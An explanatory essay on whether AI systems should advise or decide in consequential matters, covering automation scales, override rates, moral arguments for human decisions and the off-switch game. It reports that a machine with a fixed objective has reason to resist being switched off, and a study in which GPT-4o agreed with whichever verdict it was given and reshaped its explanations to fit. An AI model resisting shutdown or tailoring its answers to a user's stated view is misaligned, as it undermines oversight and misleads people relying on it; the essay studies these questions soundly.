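# AI as Adviser or Decision-Maker: Keeping Consequential Choices in Human Hands

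## What it means for a system to advise, to act or to decide

AI systems take part in decisions about credit, medical treatment, hiring, policing and the use of weapons. Some are advisers, which give information or a recommendation and leave both the choice and its execution to a person. Others, usually called agents, select actions and carry them out in pursuit of a goal. The word "agent" also has a looser sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. Some writers on AI safety would build only advisers, however capable the technology becomes. Holden Karnofsky uses the term "tool AI" for a highly capable system that works out and explains options without executing them.

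The dispute over who should choose is about consequential decisions, meaning those that seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health, livelihood or rights, or that are hard to reverse. Deleting the only copy of an archive is consequential because it can't be undone, even if it harms nobody's liberty or health. Picking a film for the evening meets neither condition. Statutes define such decisions in their own ways.

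A loan application is a convenient case, because the same software can play almost any part in it. Suppose an officer at a bank handles requests for small-business loans. A refusal affects the applicant's livelihood, and although the bank can reconsider next month, the lease on the shop may have gone by then. The bank could set up its software in five ways:

- Display: the software collects the applicant's income, debts and payment history and shows them to the officer.
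- Score: it also turns those records into a number, and the officer decides.
- Recommendation: it puts "refuse" on the officer's screen, and she accepts or rejects the advice.
- Veto window: it sends the refusal unless she objects within an hour.
- Automatic refusal: it sends the refusal at once.

The last four could all use the same statistical model. Whether it advises or acts depends on what the bank has connected it to.

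### Four functions and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that leads to an action into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option and executing it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The display automates the gathering, the score adds the analysis, and the recommendation adds much of the selection. With the veto window and the automatic refusal, the software also executes. A bank could also automate only the first and last functions, with software that fetches the records and posts the letter while the officer analyses the case and selects the outcome.

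The grading within each function goes back to an older scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, set out ten levels of automation. In the version that later writers mostly use, the levels are roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | Loan arrangement |
|---|---|---|
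| 1 | Offers no options; the person chooses and acts | Display, score |
| 2 | Lists all the options | |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommendation |
| 5 | Executes its suggestion if the person approves | Recommendation, if her click also sends the letter |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then executes | Veto window |
| 7 | Executes, then always informs the person | Automatic refusal |
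| 8 | Executes, and informs the person on request | Automatic refusal |
| 9 | Executes, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Automatic refusal |
| 10 | Decides and executes without regard to the person | Automatic refusal |

The scale grades selection and execution but barely covers the two functions that come before them. The display and the score are both at level 1, although giving a busy officer a raw payment history is very different from giving them a single number. This is a good reason to keep the four functions separate, since most of the software's influence may occur at the analysis stage, where the ten levels do not measure it.

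Shorter scales are common. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) reduces the scale to five steps. At the first step, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. At the fifth, the program attacks without human involvement. The last three steps match the last three loan arrangements almost exactly.

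### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents tend to use two phrases instead of ten levels. A human is in the loop when no action takes effect until a person approves it, and on the loop when the system acts unless a supervising person intervenes. The loan officer is in the loop with the display, the score and the recommendation, on the loop with the veto window, and out of the loop with the automatic refusal. Usage varies, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the in-the-loop case more loosely, as people taking an active part in the system's operating cycle. It also lists the human in command, who makes high-level decisions about how the system works. At the bank, that would be the credit committee, which does not see individual files.

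The two arrangements differ in practice when the officer does nothing. If she is ill for a day, the recommendation arrangement leaves the bank with a backlog, while under the veto window the bank sends out that day's refusals without her review.

So supervision on the loop needs more than a way to object. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that it requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The officer has to notice the file, form a view of it and submit her objection, all within the hour. If sixty refusals arrive together, she has a minute for each. Too little work can also be a problem. In *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), the National Research Council observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with very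 high responsibility and very little to do.

Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. Talking about "the human" can obscure this. If the bank's board wants fewer defaults and gets them, the board is in control in Chin and colleagues' sense, even though the loan officer may control nothing.

### Formal and effective authority

Neither phrase establishes who decided, because both describe procedure. A distinction from economics is more useful for describing influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real (or effective) authority, which is actual control over decisions. The paper is about firms, where a manager has the right to choose but a subordinate often knows more about the options. If the manager lacks the facts and has no time to collect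 them, she will often do best to accept the subordinate's proposal, provided that their interests overlap enough. She can still refuse, but she rarely has reason to.

In Aghion and Tirole's account, real authority depends on who has the information. They list overload and the urgency of the decision among the other factors that affect how much real authority a subordinate has, and both apply to an officer who has sixty files and one hour.

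The analogy with software has a limit. In the theory, giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative, but the superior loses control. A credit score has no initiative to encourage, so what the bank gains from the officer's loss of control is speed, lower cost and perhaps accuracy. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the score is right. Effective authority can also stay with people. If a committee chose the cut-off below which the software refuses a loan, the committee holds a good deal of that authority.

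Automation bias is another reason to expect formal and effective authority to diverge. It is the psychological tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag.

### Two tests of who decided

Suppose the bank uses the score arrangement, its guidance is to refuse anyone who scores below 600, and the officer always follows the guidance. Another bank has the same scoring model and cut-off, but its software sends the refusals automatically. Every applicant gets the same answer at both banks. Only the first bank has a human in the loop on paper, but someone who saw only the applications and the results could not tell the two banks apart.

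Let *r* be the answer that the score implies for a given file, *j* the answer that the officer would reach from her own reading of it, and *D* the outcome. At the automated bank, *D* = *r*. The same is true at the bank with the obedient officer, whatever *j* is. A first test of who decided is therefore whether the outcome would have changed if the person had judged the case differently and the system's output had stayed the same.

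It matters that the test is about the officer's judgement and not her click. The obedient officer had formal authority in that the loan would have gone out if she had pressed "grant". But she would have pressed "refuse" even if she had privately thought the applicant sound, so her opinion had no effect on the outcome. A colleague might read the same file carefully, agree with the score and refuse. She passes the test and has made the decision, even though her result is the same as the machine's, because she would have granted the loan if the file had convinced her.

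Nobody can observe what an officer would have done on a single file if she had disagreed with the system. An auditor needs many files, and the informative ones are those on which the system was wrong. The second test is therefore the correct override rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects.

People often reach for a simpler figure, the share of all recommendations that the reviewer overturns, and treat a low one as proof of rubber-stamping. It proves nothing of the kind, since the recommendations may be right. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the correct override rate and *w* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overturns by mistake, then

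overall override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

An excellent reviewer with a good system can have the same overall override rate as a nearly useless reviewer with a bad one. Suppose two branches each handle 1,000 recommendations, and in each the officer overturns ten wrong recommendations and no others. Both have an overall override rate of 1 per cent. If the first branch's system made only those ten errors, its correct override rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the officer overturns, is 100 per cent. If the second branch's system made 200 errors, the officer missed 190 of them, and the correct override rate is 5 per cent.

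The correct override rate also has weaknesses. An officer who reversed every recommendation would score 100 per cent, so *c* means little without *w*. A low rate shows that the review is not catching errors, but it does not show that the officer failed to decide, since she may have studied each file and made the same mistakes as the model. Calculating the rate also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. A bank learns whether the loans it grants default, but not whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid, so wrongful refusals are the hardest errors to count.

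### Roles between adviser and decision-maker

The loan example has five steps, but language models occupy many more positions than that. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers, published between 2023 and 2025, on language models that support human decisions. It excludes autonomous agents that bypass human judgement, so every system in the sample had a human in the loop, at least by design. Even so, it identifies 17 roles and arranges them on a spectrum from AI control to human control.

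The role taker is near the AI end. A user tells the model that it is an expert (a radiologist, or in the bank's case a credit officer) and asks for the answer. The judge, a model that rates outputs, often from other models, is also near that end. Roles such as the consensus generator, which merges opinions that people have already given, and the knowledge checker, which supplies or confirms facts, are in the middle. The implicit reasoner is towards the human end. It raises considerations under explicit instructions not to give a decision. At the bank, it might ask what the officer makes of two missed payments without recommending a decision. This restraint has a drawback, since in one experiment that Chappidi and colleagues cite, people who had to work out the answer for themselves disproportionately rejected the model's advice.

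Placing a whole system on the spectrum is harder than placing a single role, because 48 of the 113 papers combined at least two roles. The most common pair was making a prediction and explaining it. Even data processing, which sits near the human end, can influence a decision. Chappidi and colleagues point out that cleaning and structuring data involve value judgements that can affect the result. For example, loan software that leaves out the fact that an applicant has cleared an old debt has biased the decision before the loan officer starts to read.

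They also tested whether a model's role changes its output. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 hospital radiology reports, half of them from patients with a blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism), after removing the easy reports that mentioned an embolism by name. They then asked it the same diagnostic question in different roles. Accuracy ranged from 87 to 95 per cent depending on the role and on the prior verdict in the prompt. In the second-opinion role, the prompt included a doctor's verdict. On six reports, the model agreed with that verdict both when it was given as positive and when it was given as negative.

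The model's explanations also changed to fit the finding it was given. When asked to explain a positive finding and then a negative one for the same report, it cited the same small defect in the same artery both times, first as a sign of a clot and then as something that might not be enough for a diagnosis.

The experiment tested one model with one set of prompts, and no clinician took part, so it cannot show how doctors would have used the answers. It does complicate the first test, which holds the system's output fixed while the person's judgement varies. If the loan officer includes her provisional view in the prompt, *r* may shift towards *j*, and some of the resulting agreement would then reflect the system's response to her opinion. A bank that wants an independent second opinion would have to keep her view out of the prompt.

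## Moral and political reasons to leave the decision to a person

A bank that measures its correct override rate learns how much its loan officers affect the outcome, but not whether they should affect it. The four main arguments for leaving a consequential decision to a person are that a forecast does not settle what matters, that somebody has to answer for harm, that those who hold power owe reasons to the people under it, and that people should run their own lives and governments. Whether people make fewer mistakes than software varies by task, and none of these arguments depends on it.

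### Values

1. A prediction gives the chance of an outcome, but not how good or bad that outcome would be.
2. Choosing between options requires both.
3. Judgements about what is good or bad should come from people.
4. So a person has to supply part of every consequential decision.

Suppose that software puts the chance of a prisoner committing a serious crime on release at 30 per cent. Let *L* be the harm of releasing someone who then commits one, and *K* the harm of detaining someone who would not have. If *p* is the chance of a new crime, release has an expected cost of *pL* and detention has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*K*. Release is therefore the better option whenever

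*p* < *K* / (*K* + *L*).

A parole board that thinks a needless detention is as bad as a new crime should release anyone whose risk of reoffending is below 50 per cent, including this prisoner. A board that thinks a new crime is four times as bad should release only people below 20 per cent, so it should keep him in prison. Both boards can accept the same forecast, and more data about the prisoner would not show which board weighs the two mistakes correctly.

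In a 1976 book, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum drew a related distinction between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding in his narrow sense is a computation that somebody could eventually program. Choosing is the product of judgement, which can take in emotions and other non-mathematical things. In the parole example, comparing 30 with 20 is deciding, while settling on 20 was choosing. Weizenbaum concluded that computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack qualities such as compassion and wisdom.

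The obvious objection is that people can choose the values once and then let the system decide each case. The board could publish its 20 per cent threshold and have software apply it to thousands of prisoners. This has advantages, since the public can see the weights and argue about them, and two prisoners with the same record get the same answer.

This works only if someone can state the weights before seeing the cases. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, although mostly a critic of the case for human decisions, distinguishes between rules that fix in advance which facts matter, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, and instructions that leave room for facts nobody anticipated, such as one to drive reasonably. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) points out that the usual kind of machine-learning tool needs fully specified goals, while human decision-makers allow the law to leave its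 goals partly open and revise them over time. He adds that a legal system could keep this flexibility somewhere other than in the individual decision. Solove and Matsumi (2024) are more critical of automation, arguing that automated decisions rely too much on what can be quantified and that this changes the nature of the decision. If a parole program records age, offences and employment but has no field for the years a prisoner spent teaching others to read, it assesses a different question from the one the parole board used to consider.

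Huq also thought that machines were unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, and saw no prospect of that changing in the foreseeable future. He was writing about predictive tools trained on past cases. Language models can now read a prisoner's letter and discuss considerations that nobody listed beforehand, so it is harder to argue that machines can't take the relevant things into account. A better argument is that a model lacks the standing to decide. Even if it weighed everything sensibly, neither the board nor anyone else with the proper authority would have chosen how much each consideration should count.

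### Responsibility

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, somebody should be answerable for it.
2. A machine cannot be answerable, since blame and punishment mean nothing to it.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could not predict.
4. So nobody is answerable when such a machine decides, and a person should decide instead.

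The claim about makers and operators comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. People traditionally held the manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine did. Matthias argued that this stops being fair with machines that learn, such as those based on neural networks, because their makers and operators cannot, in principle, predict their behaviour. He argued that society must then either give up these machines or accept a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot close. He thought giving them up was unrealistic, so he did not go as far as concluding that a person should decide. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), argued that using autonomous weapons in war would be unethical because neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing.

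But adding a person to the process may only give the institution somebody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame for behaviour over which he had limited control.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed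 the accident mainly to human error. The operators had made errors, but the designers had left out the indicator, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running even though the pipe involved had been causing trouble for weeks.

The same thing could happen in an office. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a report that Amazon requires its more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The column warns that blaming whoever made the final decision may be unfair if the workflow did nothing about the speed of the software or people's tendency to trust it. The loan officer who has a minute for each file is in this position, because her name is on the refusal but she has very little real control over it.

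Elish's cases are a good reason to reject reviewers who are in charge in name only, but they don't show that nobody should be answerable. Elish herself wants responsibility to be located accurately, which at Three Mile Island would have meant looking at the designers, managers and regulators as well as the people on shift. So the responsibility argument supports leaving a decision to a person only where that person has enough information, time and power to control the result.

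There are also ways to narrow Matthias's gap without putting a person in charge of each decision. Even if blame requires foresight, compensation does not, so a legislature can make a company pay for harm it could not have predicted. Marino and Tamburrini (2006) take a similar approach in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, treating the problem as one of shaping policies for assigning responsibility given the limits on prediction. A system can also be unpredictable in each case but fairly predictable overall. A bank may not know which sound applicant its software will refuse next, but know from testing that it refuses about three in every hundred. Whoever approved the software knowing this rate made a decision and can answer for it.

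### Legitimacy

The philosopher John Danaher is concerned with public decisions, which people have to obey whether or not they agreed to the software. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), defines algocracy as a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so structure and limit how people can act within the system. He intends the word to be neutral, and an algocracy can still have human officials. His argument is short:

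1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
3. So that reliance is a threat to legitimate decision-making.

This is separate from the more familiar worry about privacy. A tax agency might collect its data openly and with consent, but then select people for audit in a way none of them can follow. Danaher thinks taxpayers need not understand every detail of the software, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, not just know that it identifies likely evaders. He says they often can't do this because commercial and official secrecy protects the software, machine-learning systems form rules that their own programmers may be unable to explain, and each program works in combination with many others.

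Danaher doubts that a human reviewer is the remedy. If nobody can interpret the system, the reviewer can't either. If experts can interpret it, ordinary citizens and even courts will have to rely on them, and rule by algorithm becomes epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. He also thinks the benefits of algorithmic systems may sometimes be worth some loss of participation. *The Threat of Algocracy* is therefore weak support for keeping a human in the loop, although people often cite it for that purpose. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* also disputes the central step in Danaher's argument, arguing that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights. On that view, an audit program that is hard to understand is objectionable if, for instance, it leaves a taxpayer with no way to appeal.

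Huq makes the main opposing case. He examines whether people should have a right to a human decision when the state denies them a benefit or coerces them, and he finds no general justification for one. His hardest example, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

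Huq responds to this argument for human review by saying that we should judge a system by all the errors it produces, including those that reviewers add. People with money or education are more likely to appeal, whether or not the machine was wrong about them. Reviewers then hear both true and false stories and can't easily tell them apart. If a false story succeeds, a home may go to someone who did not qualify instead of someone who did.

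He also questions whether a human decision is more dignified. A welfare applicant might prefer an impersonal program to a powerful stranger who hurries through her failings and may take a dislike to her. The complaint about missing reasons also applies to human officials, who often give none. When the US Supreme Court refuses to hear a case, it typically doesn't explain why.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead, which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the tool would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry performance standards. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, a version of the argument for general readers, adds that review should cover a predictive tool's overall performance and capacity for improvement, as well as individual cases. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better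 Decision* describes this position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

This is persuasive against a universal right to human review, but much less so against Danaher. In a footnote, Huq considers the view that the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance depends on that citizen's participation. He concedes that his legal examples may not refute it, and says only that he does not find it compelling. Yet this view is the main point of disagreement between him and Danaher. Someone who thinks legitimacy comes entirely from good results will side with Huq, but someone who thinks it also depends on how people can take part has little reason to. Huq's minimum standard is also rather weak, since the people subject to a decision usually have no say in the standards of the industry that built the tool.

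Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that work on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person affected by the decision. On this view, even when a judge, doctor or caseworker exercises sound judgement with AI support, the person affected still needs room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

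In the loan example, an officer could have a correct override rate of 100 per cent while the applicants she refuses learn only that they were refused. Another bank could refuse people automatically, but tell them which records counted against them, let them correct those records and give them access to someone who can reverse the result. The second bank gives applicants more opportunity to affect what happens to them, although only the first has a human in the loop.

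Ji thinks even this starts too late. Under existing methods of recourse, a refused applicant might learn that she would get the loan if she paid off a credit card. By then, somebody has already decided what counts as creditworthy, just as an agency may already have chosen predicted cost as its measure of medical need. Ji would give affected people a say in those earlier choices too. The argument is conceptual, and Ji does not measure how applicants fare under different arrangements. A bank would struggle to reconsider its definition of credit risk for every customer, but it could review the definition periodically with customers taking part.

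### Self-government

1. Part of what makes a life a person's own is that she chose its direction, and part of what makes a government a people's own is that they take part in running it.
2. Someone who hands these choices to a system no longer makes them.
3. So she loses something valuable, even if the system chooses well.

Ji develops the personal side of this argument using the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. People opt when they confront a transformative and often irreversible choice as their own, aware of the life it rules out, and drift when they enter a future through inertia or circumstance. A student would be drifting if she enrolled in computer science because an AI system ranked it first for her, without ever asking whether she wanted that life, even if she made every click herself. Ji accepts that someone can drift into a satisfying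 life and opt for a painful one, so the objection to drifting holds even when the outcome is good.

The political reason to leave decisions to people is that they can obstruct the government. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that even an elected government should meet resistance from its own institutions. Officials who raise objections, judges who block orders and administrators who demand justification all slow the government down, which protects people from hasty or tyrannical uses of power. Software that faithfully carried out every instruction would remove this protection. Huq similarly acknowledges that full automation makes a given power easier to exercise. He suggests that keeping a person involved in drone strikes might prevent a rapid increase in their number, if it could do so without seriously harming the war effort. But whether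 such resistance is desirable depends on the power being used, and most people would want more of it before an arrest than before a pension payment.

One objection to these arguments is that people routinely delegate decisions to experts. Patients follow surgeons' advice, taxpayers hire accountants, and voters elect representatives to study bills for them. Few people would say that a patient has given up control of her life because she did not plan her own operation. Danaher responds that relying on experts is a compromise, that people should do less of it if they can, and that data-mining may make the problem worse by widening the gap between those who control the systems and everyone else.

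It may be more useful to look at what a person delegates and whether she can take it back. The patient tells the surgeon what she wants, perhaps to walk without pain, and leaves the method to the surgeon. She can still get a second opinion or refuse the operation. The self-government argument has little force against using an AI system in the same way. It has much more force when the system also chooses the goal, as with the student's choice of career, or when the person can no longer take the decision back.

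Danaher gives a reason to think ordinary delegation could slide into this. In the human-computer chess teams of the 2000s and early 2010s, top players could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer, and teams that deferred more did better. If the same is true elsewhere, people who want good results will always have a reason to defer. Danaher fears that they will become recipients of the system's wisdom and stop shaping their own lives. They may also lose the skill they would need to make those choices themselves again. It is unclear how far the comparison extends, though, because a choice of career has no agreed measure of success as chess does.

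### Which decisions need a person each time

These arguments mostly support having people write rules, approve systems or hear appeals. They require a person at each decision only if further conditions hold.

| Argument | What it requires of any system | When a person must make each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Values | People set the weights | Nobody can state the weights before seeing the case |
| Responsibility | Someone with real control is answerable | The important control is over the single case |
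| Legitimacy | Those affected can understand and contest the grounds | They can contest them only by being heard before the decision |
| Self-government | People choose the ends and can withdraw the delegation | The choice is about the person's own life, or the state is using force |

A parole board deciding whether to release a prisoner meets most of the conditions in the right-hand column. The state is holding him by force, the relevant considerations are hard to list in advance, and he may know things that are missing from his file. The board can still publish a threshold and consult a forecast, but it should hear him before it decides, and its members need enough time to change their minds. If they always follow the score, the prisoner gets a hearing that cannot help him, and the members become a moral crumple zone when someone they released commits a crime.

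Some people would add that only a person can show mercy. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. That is correct, but a state might still want decision-makers who can show mercy.

Deciding whether to return someone to prison for breaking a parole condition takes judgment as well as fact-finding. In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), the US Supreme Court separated the question of whether the parolee broke a condition from the question of whether, if so, he should go back to prison. Huq lists parole revocation among the decisions for which the law often fixes a closed set of relevant facts, which leaves little for a human reviewer to add. But if software established that a man had missed three appointments, he would still need some way to contest the record if he had been in hospital at the time. Even if he had no excuse, somebody would have to judge whether prison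 was the right response.

Organ allocation is different because people have strong reasons to choose in advance. In the United States, committees write the rules that software uses to rank patients waiting for a liver. The ranking depends largely on a score that uses blood tests to estimate each patient's risk of dying within three months. Imagine an older man who will probably die within weeks but would gain four years from a transplant, and a younger woman who can wait six months and would gain fifteen. Ranking by urgency would give him the liver, while ranking by years gained would give it to her. No forecast shows which ranking is right, so the argument from values applies in full. But that doesn't mean a doctor should choose between them when a liver becomes available. A doctor treating one of them has a duty to that patient and is badly placed to be impartial, and a donated liver lasts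 only hours, which is too little time to hear from everyone on the list.

Legitimacy and responsibility therefore depend mostly on what happens before a liver is offered. The public can argue about the rules, the committees can answer for them, and a doctor can request an exception for a patient whose score understates the danger. Two decisions must stay with individuals when the offer arrives. The transplant team judges whether the liver suits the patient, and the patient chooses whether to have the operation.

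Ji's concern about earlier choices also applies here. A patient whose doctor never refers him for a transplant does not appear in the ranking, so neither a fairer rule nor a human check on every offer would help him. He needs a way to find out that he could have been on the list and to challenge the decision not to refer him.

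## When a human veto improves the outcome

Even where those arguments don't require a person to review each decision, an organisation may want one because she will stop some of the system's mistakes. Whether she improves the results depends on how often the system is wrong, how serious its mistakes are and how well she can tell a bad proposal from a good one.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine that pursues a goal would have a reason to let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the objective while it is off. Their game has one human and one robot. The robot has a plan whose value to the human is *U*, which may be positive or negative. It is designed to do what is best for her, but it does not know *U* exactly. It moves first and has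 three options:

- Act: it carries out the plan without asking, for an expected value of E[*U*].
- Stop: it switches itself off, for a value of 0.
- Defer: it shows the plan to the human, who either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

Suppose she judges perfectly. She allows the plan if *U* is positive and blocks it if *U* is negative, so the expected value of deferring is E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is at least E[*U*], because her veto replaces negative values with zeros and leaves the others unchanged, and at least 0, because no negative values remain. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or stopping, and it is strictly better whenever the plan could be either good or bad. This is true even if the robot is highly confident in the plan, although the gain shrinks as its confidence grows.

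The argument holds only if her decision depends on the plan's value. If she allowed plans at random, the expected result of deferring would be an average of the results of acting and stopping, which is never better than the better of the two. The loan officer who always follows the score doesn't help either, because deferring to her gives the same result as acting, but later.

Now put in some numbers. A plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and deferring to a perfect judge has an expected value of 7. Let *e* be the rate at which a less than perfect judge errs, on good and bad plans alike. (In the earlier formula for override rates, *e* was the system's error rate.) She allows a good plan with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring to her is worth

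0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. Someone only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is worth consulting here, because acting on this plan is barely better than doing nothing.

If the plan is good with probability 0.99 and the payoffs stay the same, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. The veto helps only if *e* is below about 0.02. A judge who errs 10 per cent of the time would raise the value of the first plan from 1 to 5.7, but lower the value of the second from 9.7 to about 8.9. So as a system becomes more reliable, its reviewer must too, or the veto will do more harm than good.

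### How mistakes change the answer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that people make mistakes. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. For adults, they use a model in which mistakes are less likely when more is at stake. The chance that the human allows a plan worth *U* is 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β set at 5, the human would block about 12 per cent of plans worth +10 but allow only about 2 per cent of plans worth −20. Deferring to this person in the first example would be worth about 6.1.

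They also derive a general condition. Suppose the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over its next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*),

where π(*U*) is the chance that she allows the plan, π′ is the slope of that function, and *C* is the event that she reverses what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions respond strongly to the plan's value. The second is what it would expect to lose if she reversed it just as often but at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the normal distribution and this model of human error unrealistic in most cases. It extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

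A single error rate can also hide whether a reviewer's vetoes help overall, because it combines the bad plans she approves with the good plans she blocks. Among 1,000 plans like the second one, 990 are good and 10 are bad. Blocking all 10 bad plans saves 200, but each good plan she blocks loses 10, so blocking 20 good plans cancels the benefit. If she catches only half of the bad plans, blocking 10 good ones is enough to cancel it.

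The worked example also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the system's, meaning that she is as likely to judge a plan correctly when the system is wrong as when it is right. In practice, both may rely on the same faulty record. If one plan in every 100 is bad and she approves them all, she is right 99 per cent of the time but adds nothing. The example also assumes that everyone knows the payoffs and that waiting for an answer does no harm, which can be true of a payment held until morning but not of emergency braking.

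The robot's estimate of its own reliability matters because, in the game, the robot chooses whether to ask. Suppose it puts the chance of a good plan at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.7, and the available judge errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 8.9, so it acts. Acting is really worth 1 and deferring 5.7, so the robot's overconfidence loses 4.7 per plan. If it instead puts the chance at 0.7 when the true figure is 0.99, it asks when it should have acted, and loses only about 0.8. The numbers depend on the payoffs, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a similar general lesson, that an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

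A designer can't solve the problem just by making the system very uncertain. In simulations, more uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but, beyond a certain point, lowered the value the robot produced. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Doubt about the system's reliability is a better reason to give a veto to a reviewer who makes mistakes. Suppose the developer is 90 per cent sure that the system's plans are good 99 per cent of the time, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they are good only 70 per cent of the time. The developer should then expect 96.1 per cent of plans to be good. A reviewer would improve the outcome with an error rate of up to about 7.5 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent if the 99 per cent figure were certain.

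### Experts against formulas

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with simple statistical rules long before people were reviewing the output of machine learning systems. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways of combining the same information about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks about the information informally, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns it into a prediction.

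Paul Meehl started the argument with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which reviewed about twenty studies comparing the two methods. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined a much larger set of studies on health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average, but it did substantially better in only 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

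These results are about experts working without the formula, so they do not directly test a veto. An expert who sees the formula's answer and changes it only for a good reason could in theory do better than either the formula or the expert alone. Meehl himself described such a case, now called the broken leg exception. A formula gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he broke his leg this morning. The observer should ignore the formula, because it has no data on broken legs and a man who has just broken his leg will almost certainly stay home.

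Real exceptions are rarely so clear. A parole officer may treat a prisoner's new job as a broken leg even though the formula already counts employment, or new jobs make little difference. Suppose a hundred files contain one genuine exception, and the officer believes she has found ten. Even if the genuine one is among them, she has overridden the formula nine times without good reason. If the formula was the better guide in those nine cases, the harm from overriding it could easily outweigh the benefit of the one she got right. Recognisable exceptions are therefore a good reason to allow overrides, but they don't show that people will use overrides well.

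### Judges and bail

Bail is a useful test because judges make many bail decisions and the courts later learn what many defendants did. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used machine learning to predict which defendants would commit a crime if released before trial. In one simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk either reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

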